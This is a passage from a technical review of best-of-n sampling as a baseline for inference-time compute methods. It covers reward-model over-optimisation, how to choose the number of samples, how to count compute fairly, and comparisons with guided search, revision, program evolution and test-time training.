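As the number of samples n grows, the first term shrinks because good outputs become more likely to appear, but the second grows because overrated outputs do too. The best balance is at n of about ε^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that no choice of n improves on this in the worst case. The best possible method has a shortfall of only about ε. With an error of 0.001, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

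InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, uses the scores to calculate a threshold, then accepts a candidate with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds that threshold. A single overrated output therefore has less influence than in best-of-n, which always returns the top-scoring candidate. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is. Unlike the guarantee for best-of-n, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. On GSM8K with an open reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism stayed level.

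*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to best-of-n. It replaces expected reward with the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen output beats a fresh sample from the generator. It also measures the reward model by how often it ranks two samples in the wrong order, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can be much worse.

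The two results are compatible because they use different measures. In the worst cases for expected reward, a few rare outputs are extremely good. Missing them greatly lowers the expected reward but barely changes the win rate, which counts a wide win the same as a narrow one. With a perfect reranker, the best of n samples beats a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% for 16 samples and 99.9% for 1,000. Under the growth law, going from 16 samples to 1,000 nearly doubles the gain in quality. The win rate suits a chatbot whose developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, while expected reward suits a search for a rare, exceptional result, such as an unusually fast program.

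When answers are either right or wrong, as in much of the research on inference-time compute, the two measures are equivalent, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by both. These worst-case guarantees also describe the least favourable reward model with a given error, not a typical one. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang's own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or matched it with fewer samples.

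According to both papers, too large an n leads to over-optimisation. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top 1/M. With 1,000 samples and M = 50, the system picks at random from the best 20. For a fixed M, drawing more samples makes the selection more precise but no more extreme. But the developer still has to choose M, which is about as hard as choosing n.

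### Choosing the number of samples

The right n depends on the generator, the reranker, the problem and the resources needed to generate each sample. Those resources matter even without over-optimisation, because later samples add less. Under the growth law, a perfect reranker gains 0.56 standard deviations from the second sample and only 0.03 from the seventeenth. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of n as a trade-off between a higher expected reward and the resources needed to generate more answers.

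When past data with known rewards are available, a developer can estimate and compare the value of different numbers of samples, n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) offers two rules for choosing n. The first picks the n with the highest estimated value, which approaches the best choice as the data grow but can do worse than a single sample when data are scarce. The second rule is more cautious. For each n, it calculates an improvement over a single sample that the data support with high confidence. It then picks the n with the largest such improvement, or a single sample if none is positive.

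*Tail Competition* instead uses the distribution of scores to estimate whether further samples risk putting a wrong answer on top, so the system can stop early without knowing any correct answers. The method assumes that right and wrong answers form two separate groups of scores, with the right ones higher. It is less reliable when the groups overlap in other ways, and its estimates would be misleading if the reward model scored wrong answers higher on average.

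*Distributional Process Reward Models* chooses n separately for each question, using a process reward model's estimate of how likely the generator is to succeed. With raw scores, the number of samples was nearly the same for every question, and accuracy stayed flat. Calibrating the scores to match actual success rates more closely made the number of samples vary more, and accuracy then rose steadily with the budget. The 1B Llama model could not solve the AIME problems, so extra samples were pointless, and the method drew few of them.

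### Spending more on the judge

A system can also keep the candidates fixed and use extra computation to judge them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., November 2026) tested how much this helps when a model scores its own answers. The potential gain from selection was still large for the strongest models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents, the rate of success in at least one of five attempts was higher than the single-attempt rate by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

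They looked at pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer. If p is the chance that the judge scores the wrong answer at least as high as the right one, then

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and the second is the variance, which reflects changes from one evaluation to the next. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces the variance. If the judge leans towards the right answer, p then falls towards 0 and the error disappears. But if it leans towards the wrong one, p rises towards 1, and more computation makes the judge more consistently wrong.

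In experiments with SCORPIO, a new scoring method, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote 128 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. SCORPIO puts the answers into random groups of four, asks the model to score each group together, and averages the scores over several rounds. It beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles, but the methods reached similar accuracy on programming.

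As Buvanesh and colleagues ran more evaluations, the variance kept falling, but the bias soon levelled off. They estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Some of that gap may not be real, since coverage in mathematics counts answers that are right by luck. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also levelled off on an agent test, 9 points below coverage with only eight candidates.

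In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced the bias by having other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's answers. Other models may help because they make different mistakes, as Ostendorf's second speech recogniser did.

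## What makes a comparison with this baseline fair

Best-of-n can use almost any amount of computation, depending on n. To compare it with another method on a matched budget, researchers must choose which resource to count and must keep the other conditions equal.

### Counting operations

Tan and colleagues counted arithmetic operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token it reads or writes. Let G be the number of parameters in the generator and R the number in the reranker. If the prompt has P tokens, each output has T tokens and the reranker reads S tokens per candidate, then n scored samples take

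C = 2G(P + nT) + 2RnS

operations. The generator reads the prompt only once because it can store the result and reuse it for every sample.

A 7B generator with a 200-token prompt takes 2 × 7 billion × 300, or 4.2 trillion, operations to produce one unscored 100-token answer. For 16 samples, it processes the prompt once and generates 1,600 answer tokens, which takes 25.2 trillion operations. A 0.5B reranker that reads 200 tokens per candidate adds 3.2 trillion, bringing the total to 28.4 trillion. Sixteen scored samples therefore take about seven times as much computation as one unscored answer.

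A reranker with 7 billion parameters would raise the total to 70 trillion operations, nearly 17 times as many as the single answer needs. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This omission matters little for a short translation but more for a long chain of reasoning.

### How the unit changes the winner

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measured budgets in calls to the model, tokens and money. The price is

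c = α₁ × input tokens + α₂ × output tokens,

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token. These units can favour different methods. Suppose that the 7B generator writes eight drafts in succession instead of drawing 16 samples. Before each revision it reads the prompt and the previous draft, and it returns the last draft without scoring any. The table compares the two methods, assuming that an output token costs three times as much as an input token.

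| Resource | 16 scored samples | 8 successive drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the generator | 16 | 8 |
| Tokens the generator reads or writes | 1,800 | 3,100 |
| Operations, including the reranker | 28 trillion | 43 trillion |
| Price of the generator's tokens (one input token = 1) | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Tokens written one after another | 100 | 800 |
| Candidates to score | 16 | 0 |

Sampling uses fewer tokens and operations, and it is faster if all the samples run at once. The drafts need fewer calls, and they cost slightly less because they use more input tokens but fewer output tokens. If the system stores the processed prompt and reuses it for every draft, as it does for the samples, the drafts take only 24 trillion operations, which is fewer than sampling takes. Both methods should therefore be allowed the same reuse.

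On some tasks, scoring candidates takes the most resources. If testing one candidate means running an experiment for an hour, the number of evaluations matters more than the number of tokens. Evaluations are a natural unit for program evolution, in which a system repeatedly tests and rewrites programs.

Memory can also determine which approach is better. A 14B translation model needs less memory than a 72B model, and its eight samples rivalled a single sample from the larger one. Tan and colleagues describe the smaller model as slower because it has to generate more text, but Galanti's team found that small programming models were faster when serving a single user.

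Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, combined accuracy, tokens and delay in one score:

U = accuracy − λ₁ × tokens − λ₂ × seconds.

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ according to how much tokens and time matter. For example, if one method is right 50% of the time and takes 40 seconds, and another is right 45% of the time and takes 5 seconds, the slower one is better only if saving a second is worth less than 0.14 percentage points of accuracy.

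One study compared voting and best-of-n on mathematics problems with a beam search guided by a process reward model. Beam search was the most accurate but used far more tokens and time, partly because the partial solutions had to advance together. A small network chose a method for each question. It often picked beam search when the penalties on tokens and time were low, and switched to methods that used less of them as the penalties rose.

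The token count covered only the generator's output. The generator had 1.5 billion parameters and the process reward model had 7 billion, so scoring a candidate in one pass took more than four times as many operations as generating it. The measured times did include scoring.

For someone buying a system, price is the most relevant unit, and other measures can be misleading. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite a Mistral chart that compared models by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has about as many active parameters as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Prices also change, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts that readers can multiply by current prices. For scientific comparisons of methods, they consider compute a more stable measure.

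The test should also match how people will use the system. In NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, the model gets a whole novel and all the questions about it together. In that setting, retrieving relevant passages cost half as much as reading the whole novel. When Kapoor and colleagues asked the questions one at a time, as a reader would, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much, at about the same accuracy.

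### A reranker that works without the answer key

A fair test uses only information that the system would have in normal use. Wang and colleagues examined this with Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on a failed attempt before trying again. Reflexion beat majority voting by a wide margin when it could use an answer key to see which attempt was right, but did worse than voting without the key. If a method may use the answer key, best-of-n should have it too. The best-of-n score is then its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

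Asking the model to check itself is a weaker substitute. When GPT-4 judged answers to GSM8K problems, it accepted 99.2% of the correct ones but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

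Even the smaller gain is calculated by counting a question as solved if any submission was right, although a user would have to choose the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of that loss on some tests.

### Equal effort and repeated runs

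The developers of a new method may try many prompts and settings before they publish. The baseline should get the same prompts, the same number of worked examples and as much temperature tuning, done on tasks set aside for tuning. Otherwise a gain may come from the tuning rather than the method itself. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks for AI agents and found that seven had no held-out tasks and no announced plan to add any.

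A fair comparison must also test both methods on the same problems. HumanEval lacks example tests for three of its 164 problems. Reflexion left out problems without example tests, while LDB, a debugging method, added the missing tests. Their published scores therefore come from slightly different sets of problems.

Sampling makes results vary between runs, so a single run can be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues ran each method on HumanEval five times. Many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five runs, while some published baselines were lower than the worst. But repeating a test can be expensive. SWE-bench has more than 2,000 tasks, so one run of the programming agent SWE-Agent with a limit of $4 per task could cost over $8,000.

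### A curve instead of a point

A method that beats the baseline with ten samples may lose to it with a hundred, so the result of a comparison at one budget can depend on which budget the researchers chose. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown called for curves that show performance against compute. He argued that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety, because models increasingly do better with more compute.

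METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a single budget is enough if scores have already levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues found one benchmark where scores had nearly levelled off and another where they were still rising. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range.

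These curves are easy to misread because their compute axis is usually logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies the compute used. If every tenfold increase adds ten points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much compute, yet the graph shows a straight line. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this problem in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) and notes that the curves for repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. A straight line in a company's graph is therefore little evidence that its method beats repeated sampling.

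Ord asks companies to plot repeated sampling and human performance next to their own results. When they compare a new model with an old one, the two curves should at least overlap in the amount of compute used. OpenAI's published results for o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not meet this condition. The lower-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest-compute version of o1, so part of its higher score could have come from the extra compute.

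### The case for requiring the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about new ideas, because simply calling a model again can raise accuracy. They tested this on HumanEval with two methods that call GPT-4 up to five times and stop at the first program that passes the example tests. *Retry* keeps the temperature at zero, where GPT-4's answers still vary slightly, while *warming* gradually raises it to 0.5. Both are forms of best-of-n that draw one sample at a time and use the tests as a verifier.

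Kapoor and colleagues compared these baselines with LDB, Reflexion and LATS, which searches through a tree of possible programs. The table gives their averages over five runs, all with GPT-4.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

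Warming matched the best complex method at less than half its price. LATS cost over 50 times as much as warming and was less accurate. A cheaper version of LDB, which used GPT-3.5 for debugging, scored 91.0% for $2.19, making it a reasonable choice for someone who wanted to spend less. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared the complex method it proposed with retrying or warming on HumanEval. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether the scores had risen because of planning, reflection and debugging or because of the extra calls.

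HumanEval was a weak test of complex methods because GPT-4 already solved nearly 90% of the problems with one attempt at each. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these methods may help more on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions about mathematics, common sense and facts. They gave each method up to 20 calls per question and used majority voting as the baseline. In one method, six copies of a model answered separately and then debated for two more rounds. The first six answers were equivalent to six independent samples, but the later rounds helped less than drawing more samples did. The answers became more alike in each round, so the copies could settle on a shared mistake. At equal budgets, voting usually beat both debate and Reflexion, and it roughly matched them on the one set of questions where it didn't win.

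The baseline did not always win. *Tree of Thoughts* generates possible next steps, uses a model to judge them and continues with the best. With GPT-4, it clearly beat voting on the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, where voting's score levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, voting was better. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of which method is best for current ones. But they show that the better method can depend on the generator, which is a reason to repeat the comparison for each new model.

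### Objections

Many tasks have no reliable reranker, but a researcher can still use a majority vote for short answers, MBR decoding for longer text or a language model as judge. Guided search needs a way to choose which partial answers to keep, and the same method can often rank complete samples. If nothing can distinguish good candidates from bad ones, the baseline is weak, but reporting it still shows whether the new method solves a problem that sampling can't.

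An agent that acts in the world can't always try again, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and one attempt can affect the next. WebArena, a test for web agents, includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often a user can post, so an agent that has just posted is more likely to fail its next task. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's actions change its surroundings.

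Some agents can work in a copy of the environment, as programming agents do when they test several changes before submitting one. Others can propose several actions and rank them before carrying one out. If an agent can do neither, the objection holds, and the fair baseline is a single attempt.

Delay may matter more than total computation to a person waiting for an answer, which is a good reason to compare methods at equal delay. This comparison often favours best-of-n because the samples can run at the same time, though the advantage is smaller on a busy server.

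Teaching a model to reason better may take a great deal of compute once and then save some on every answer, so a comparison of inference alone leaves out the training compute. Researchers can report the costs of training and inference separately and calculate how many answers it takes for the savings to cover the training. If training costs $10,000 and saves one cent per answer, it takes a million answers. Kapoor and colleagues did this calculation for an automatic search for cheaper prompts, which recovered its cost after 1,350 tasks. The calculation should also include any training of the reranker.

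### Training a model for repeated sampling

Planning for repeated sampling can also change which model a developer should train. A widely used rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. This is meant to produce the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. A smaller model trained on more text may be slightly worse per sample, but it can generate more samples with the same compute.

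*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates this trade-off. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Drawing k samples takes about 2Nk operations for each token of output length. With both budgets fixed, a smaller N allows a larger D and a larger k.

In one comparison, the training budget was 2.56 × 10^19 operations and the inference budget was 2 billion operations per token. Within these budgets, a model with 37 million parameters could train on about 115 billion tokens (3,100 per parameter) and draw 27 samples, while a model with 455 million parameters could train on about 9.4 billion tokens (close to the Chinchilla rule) and draw two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, coverage was 49.9% for the smaller model and 27.3% for the larger one.

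The best of the small, heavily trained models beat the best model chosen by the Chinchilla rule on all eight tasks. Some scores were very low, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, although the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was somewhat lower.

The experiments covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters. Coverage also assumes a perfect reranker that uses no computation. A 0.5B reranker would be more than 13 times the size of the 37M generator, so scoring 27 samples could take far more computation than generating them. Counting the reranker's computation would favour larger generators with fewer samples.

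Most comparisons of inference methods start with a trained model and show which method suits it. A developer who has not yet trained a model has to choose the model and the method together, because the best model for 27 samples may not be the best model for one long answer.

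## Sampling and reranking against guided search, revision and program evolution

Best-of-n generates each candidate independently, so nothing in one candidate can improve the next. Guided search instead scores unfinished answers and continues the promising ones, revision shows the model its earlier answers, and program evolution rewrites programs that have scored well. Test-time training changes the model's weights while it works on a problem. Researchers have compared all four with independent sampling at roughly equal budgets, but measured those budgets in different units.

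### Guided search

Snell and colleagues tested guided search on 500 competition problems from MATH, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. Their beam search builds a solution step by step. With a budget of N = 16 and a beam width of M = 4, the generator writes 16 possible first steps. A process reward model scores them, the search keeps the best N/M = 4, and the generator writes four possible next steps for each, for 16 again. The search ends with 16 solutions, and a weighted vote picks the answer. Best-of-n applied the same reward model and weighted vote to 16 independent solutions.

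They also tried lookahead search, which continues each solution by up to k more steps before scoring it. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes more generation, so they counted its budget as N × (k + 1).

The reward model estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. To label each step for training, Snell and colleagues sampled many completions from it and counted how many were right. They had first tried the human step labels that Lightman's team published, but even best-of-n easily exploited the resulting reward model, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and they differed too much from PaLM 2's.

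With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for its budget. The likely cause was over-optimisation of the reward model's score, since some of the solutions that search favoured ended in repetitive, empty steps or were only one or two steps long. Beam search applies the score at every step, while best-of-n applies it only to finished solutions, so beam search selects more strongly for whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

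The results also depended on question difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

They therefore chose the best search setting for each difficulty group, using half of the questions to choose and the other half to test. With 16 solutions per question, this performed nearly as well as best-of-n with 64. The paper's abstract calls the approach more than four times as efficient as best-of-n, but the detailed results for guided search support only "nearly" and "up to" four times. The 16-solution budget also excludes the 2,048 samples used to estimate each question's difficulty, 128 times as many. Snell and colleagues excluded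 them to show what good allocation could achieve, and suggest that a working system could reuse them in its search.

They also asked whether extra inference could replace a larger model. They compared the small model with one about 14 times its size that gave a single answer, giving both the same total compute for training and inference. When the model would answer few questions relative to its training compute, extra inference was often better. With heavier use, it was still better on easy questions, but the larger model was better on hard ones.

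#### Spreading the budget across steps

REBASE, a search method that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference Scaling Laws*, divides its budget among steps according to their scores. If the search still needs B solutions, a step with score Rⱼ gets

Wⱼ = round(B × exp(Rⱼ/T) / Σ exp(Rₖ/T))

continuations, where T controls how strongly the budget favours high scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, with B = 16 and T = 0.2. They get 11, 4, 1 and 0 continuations. A search that kept only the best step would give it all 16, and lose everything if that score was wrong.

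The table gives Wu and colleagues' results on the same 500 MATH problems, with a weighted vote choosing the answer for both methods.

| Generator | Independent samples | Operations per question | REBASE, 32 solutions | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256 samples) | 870 trillion | 45.0% | 136 trillion |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256 samples) | 1,000 trillion | 46.8% | 148 trillion |
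| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64 samples) | 1,210 trillion | 49.2% | 708 trillion |

REBASE scored higher than voting at every budget tested. As in Snell's experiments, the gain came from the harder problems, and the two methods were about equal on the easier ones. The sevenfold reduction in compute for Llemma-7B may exaggerate the difference, because voting gains little from its last hundred samples and might have scored nearly as well with fewer.

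The count of operations also seems to leave out the reward model, which had 34 billion parameters. Per sample, the count for Llemma-34B is 4.8 times that for Llemma-7B, which is the ratio of their sizes. The same reward model scored both, so including it would have made the ratio smaller. REBASE would probably still be ahead with the reward model included, since it had far fewer solutions to score. But including it would undermine another of the paper's conclusions, that the 7B generator matched the 34B one with half the compute, because scoring one of the 7B model's solutions takes nearly five times as many operations as writing it.

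Monte Carlo tree search, however, which tests a step by generating complete solutions from it, scored below independent sampling at every budget. Many of its trial solutions never became candidates, and others were unfinished, so fewer solutions were left for the vote.

#### Choosing a promising opening

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a search that needs only two rounds. The generator writes several openings of 100 tokens and completes each one multiple times. A reward model scores the finished answers, and the method fits a normal curve to the highest scores from each opening. It uses each curve to predict the best score the opening would reach with many more completions, then uses the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction.

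Suppose completions of opening A average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and completions of opening B average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. By the growth law for best-of-n, the best of 1,000 completions would score about 8.2 for A and 10.5 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower average.

With 1,000 responses per problem, a 1B Llama model's best answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems had a total reward model score of 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-n. For a 7B Qwen model the totals were 256.0 and 247.1, but the paper elsewhere gives 337.9 as that model's best-of-1,000 total, so the size of the Qwen gain is unclear. These scores don't measure how many answers were right. Some of the gain may be over-optimisation, because the method selects more strongly for reward model score than best-of-n does.

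Li and colleagues also prove that the search has an advantage in a simple case where scores are normally distributed, both between openings and among completions of the same opening. If the two variances are equal, the search with a large budget of N responses does at least as well as best-of-n with N^1.125 responses, which is about three times as many when N is 10,000. The advantage disappears if all openings are equally promising.

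#### A comparison at equal time

In *StarOR*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared search with best-of-n by running time. Their system turns a written description of a planning problem into a program for a standard mathematical solver. An early mistake, such as a badly defined variable, spoils everything that follows. StarOR therefore searches in four stages, starting with the type of problem, then its variables, then its objective and constraints, and finally the code. At each stage it samples K versions, completes each one into a program, and scores them by whether they run and how far their results agree, among other signals. It also uses the scores to train a small temporary addition to the model.

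On 166 difficult problems, with Qwen3-4B as the generator, StarOR scored 23.5% in 56 seconds, and best-of-8 scored 20.3% in 63 seconds. With more time, StarOR scored 25.9% in 94 seconds, and best-of-32 scored 24.9% in 104 seconds. That one-point lead amounts to fewer than two problems, and StarOR's figure comes from a single run. StarOR reached 32.5% in 205 seconds and 37.3% in 23 minutes. The comparison with best-of-n at these longer times is unknown, because the experiment stopped at 32 samples, while the best-of-n score was still rising.

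Across five tests, StarOR averaged 65.0% and best-of-16 averaged 48.5%, but StarOR took two and a half times as long on the difficult problems. AutoFormulator, an earlier tree search for the same task, averaged 45.2%, below best-of-16.

### Revision

According to Snell and colleagues, simply asking a model to correct its own reasoning rarely helps, so they trained PaLM 2-S* to revise its answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the right one, to teach the model to fix a mistake rather than start again. When answering new questions, the model was given its last four answers before writing another.

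Accuracy rose gradually over a chain of revisions, but about 38% of right answers became wrong at the next revision, so revision still needed a reranker or a vote to choose among all the answers in the chain. With either method, a chain of N revisions narrowly beat N independent answers from the same model.

Putting the whole budget into successive revisions worked best on easy questions, but on hard ones it was better to start several independent chains and revise each, perhaps because the first approach was more often wrong. When the mix was chosen for each level of difficulty, 64 answers beat 256 independent ones. This supports the fourfold saving better than the search results do, but the count again leaves out the samples used to estimate difficulty.

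In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent sampling did better than revision in newer models, which they did not train to revise. The models included Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They answered the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems, with up to eight solutions per question. A vote chose among the independent mathematics answers, and tests chose among the independent programs. When revising, a model saw either its previous solution or all its earlier ones, and only its final solution was scored. The revision prompt "Please re-answer" worked slightly better on mathematics than asking the model to find and fix problems.

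To explain the gap, Gu and colleagues used a vote or tests to choose among the revised solutions, as they had with independent sampling. This narrowed the gap on programming but did not close it. With a perfect verifier, the gap remained and sometimes grew, so the revised solutions contained fewer right answers.

Longer input did not explain it either. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed when up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code came before each programming question. It was 62.2% with no added code and 63.2% with the most.

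The remaining explanation was a lack of variety. After seeing earlier solutions, the models wrote much less reasoning and often repeated themselves. On one AIME question, Qwen3 answered 147 twice in a row with nearly the same argument, although the correct answer was 735. Even error messages from failed tests did not always help, and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program three times in one chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs had an average similarity of 0.88 when written independently and 0.96 when each revised the last, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

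These comparisons used equal numbers of solutions. Revised solutions contained less reasoning and may have used fewer tokens, so the gap could be smaller at equal computation. The results may also be consistent with Snell's, because Snell's team had trained its model to make useful changes.

A similar loss of variety may explain why debate between copies of a model usually lost to voting in the tests by Wang's team.

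### Program evolution

A program-evolution system keeps a collection of programs, selects some, and asks a language model to improve or combine them. It then runs and scores the new programs and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds this way. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked how much of such systems' success came from their complex design in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*.

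The comparison used two baselines. Plain sampling generates many independent programs with the model and keeps the best. The sequential variant generates a batch, then prompts the model with a random selection of the programs that ran successfully to produce another batch. The selection doesn't favour higher-scoring programs, so this is a very simple form of evolution. The table shows how often each baseline matched or beat a specialised system with the same resources.

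| Tasks | Rival | Equal resource | Plain sampling | Sequential variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Hard scheduling and routing-type problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve is an open system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. On the mathematical problems, all methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts. Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five, so it was competitive but slightly worse overall. The sequential variant did better, with four wins, two ties and three losses. Some margins were tiny, as in packing 26 circles into a square, where the radii added up to 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.63590 for the sequential variant. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per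 problem because each run was expensive. Since independent programs can run at the same time, the baselines took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both baselines found 438, more than ShinkaEvolve's 402 but far fewer than the 593 that AlphaEvolve, also an evolutionary method, had already found. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and it had more expert guidance.

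Expert guidance can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing result in all three runs when the prompt was full of hints about the problem, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, plain sampling, the sequential variant and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482.

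The clearest evidence against plain sampling came from the machine learning competitions, where it did worse than AIDE on eight of ten. The sequential variant did better, which suggests that building on earlier programs helped even without an elaborate way of choosing them. The conclusion that at least one baseline was competitive everywhere is also slightly generous, because it is based on whichever of the two did better on each set of tasks.

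#### Evolved programs against a vote

Program evolution can also design an *agentic scaffold*, a program that calls a language model several times to answer a question. Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds from plain sampling and from two systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS. They selected each method's scaffold on AIME 2024 and tested it on AIME 2025, with GPT-4.1 nano answering the questions. All the selected scaffolds did worse than a majority vote over five or ten answers.

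The search methods had chosen scaffolds partly because of lucky scores. They ran each scaffold only three times on the 30 validation questions, so its measured accuracy varied between runs. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of this accuracy to half a percentage point takes more than 60 evaluations per question. With three evaluations, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points, and the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about five points more accurate than it was.

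Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one improved plain sampling. With this more careful measurement, sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote over ten answers, which requires no search.

#### A case where evolution won

Pirazzini and Lange (2026) found a modest advantage for evolution in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. They searched for faster programs for least squares, the problem of fitting a linear relationship to data with the smallest total squared error. The evolutionary method, ShinkaEvolve, and best-of-n sampling each produced 200 programs from the same starting program and instructions. On one task, evolution's program was 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, and sampling's was 1.48 times as fast. On a second task, evolution's program was 1.15 times as fast as sampling's.

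These results cover only two tasks, with equal numbers of programs but not necessarily equal spending. Lange is also one of ShinkaEvolve's developers. On the second task, splitting the evolutionary budget into two runs of 100 programs produced a slower result than plain sampling, so a single comparison may depend partly on chance. Instructions mattered here too, since 200 samples with less context and a more basic starting program brought no improvement on either task.

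Even so, when programs are scored on running time, many small improvements can each improve the score. Program evolution can accumulate these improvements over successive versions, whereas an independent sample has to include them all at once.

### Test-time training

Test-time training updates the generator's weights using its own scored attempts at the current problem. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, compared it with best-of-n on writing GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. The goal was a correct kernel that ran faster than a standard version. The generator was GPT-OSS-120B, which Barnes had first trained on 80 similar tasks. Both methods could draw 320 samples for a group of five tasks, so best-of-n had 64 per task.

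Barnes reports that best-of-64 found at least one successful program for all five tasks, while only 30.6% of the individual programs from test-time training succeeded. By that per-program measure, best-of-n succeeded 39.8% of the time. Its lead of 9.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation across the three training runs, which was 11.3 points.

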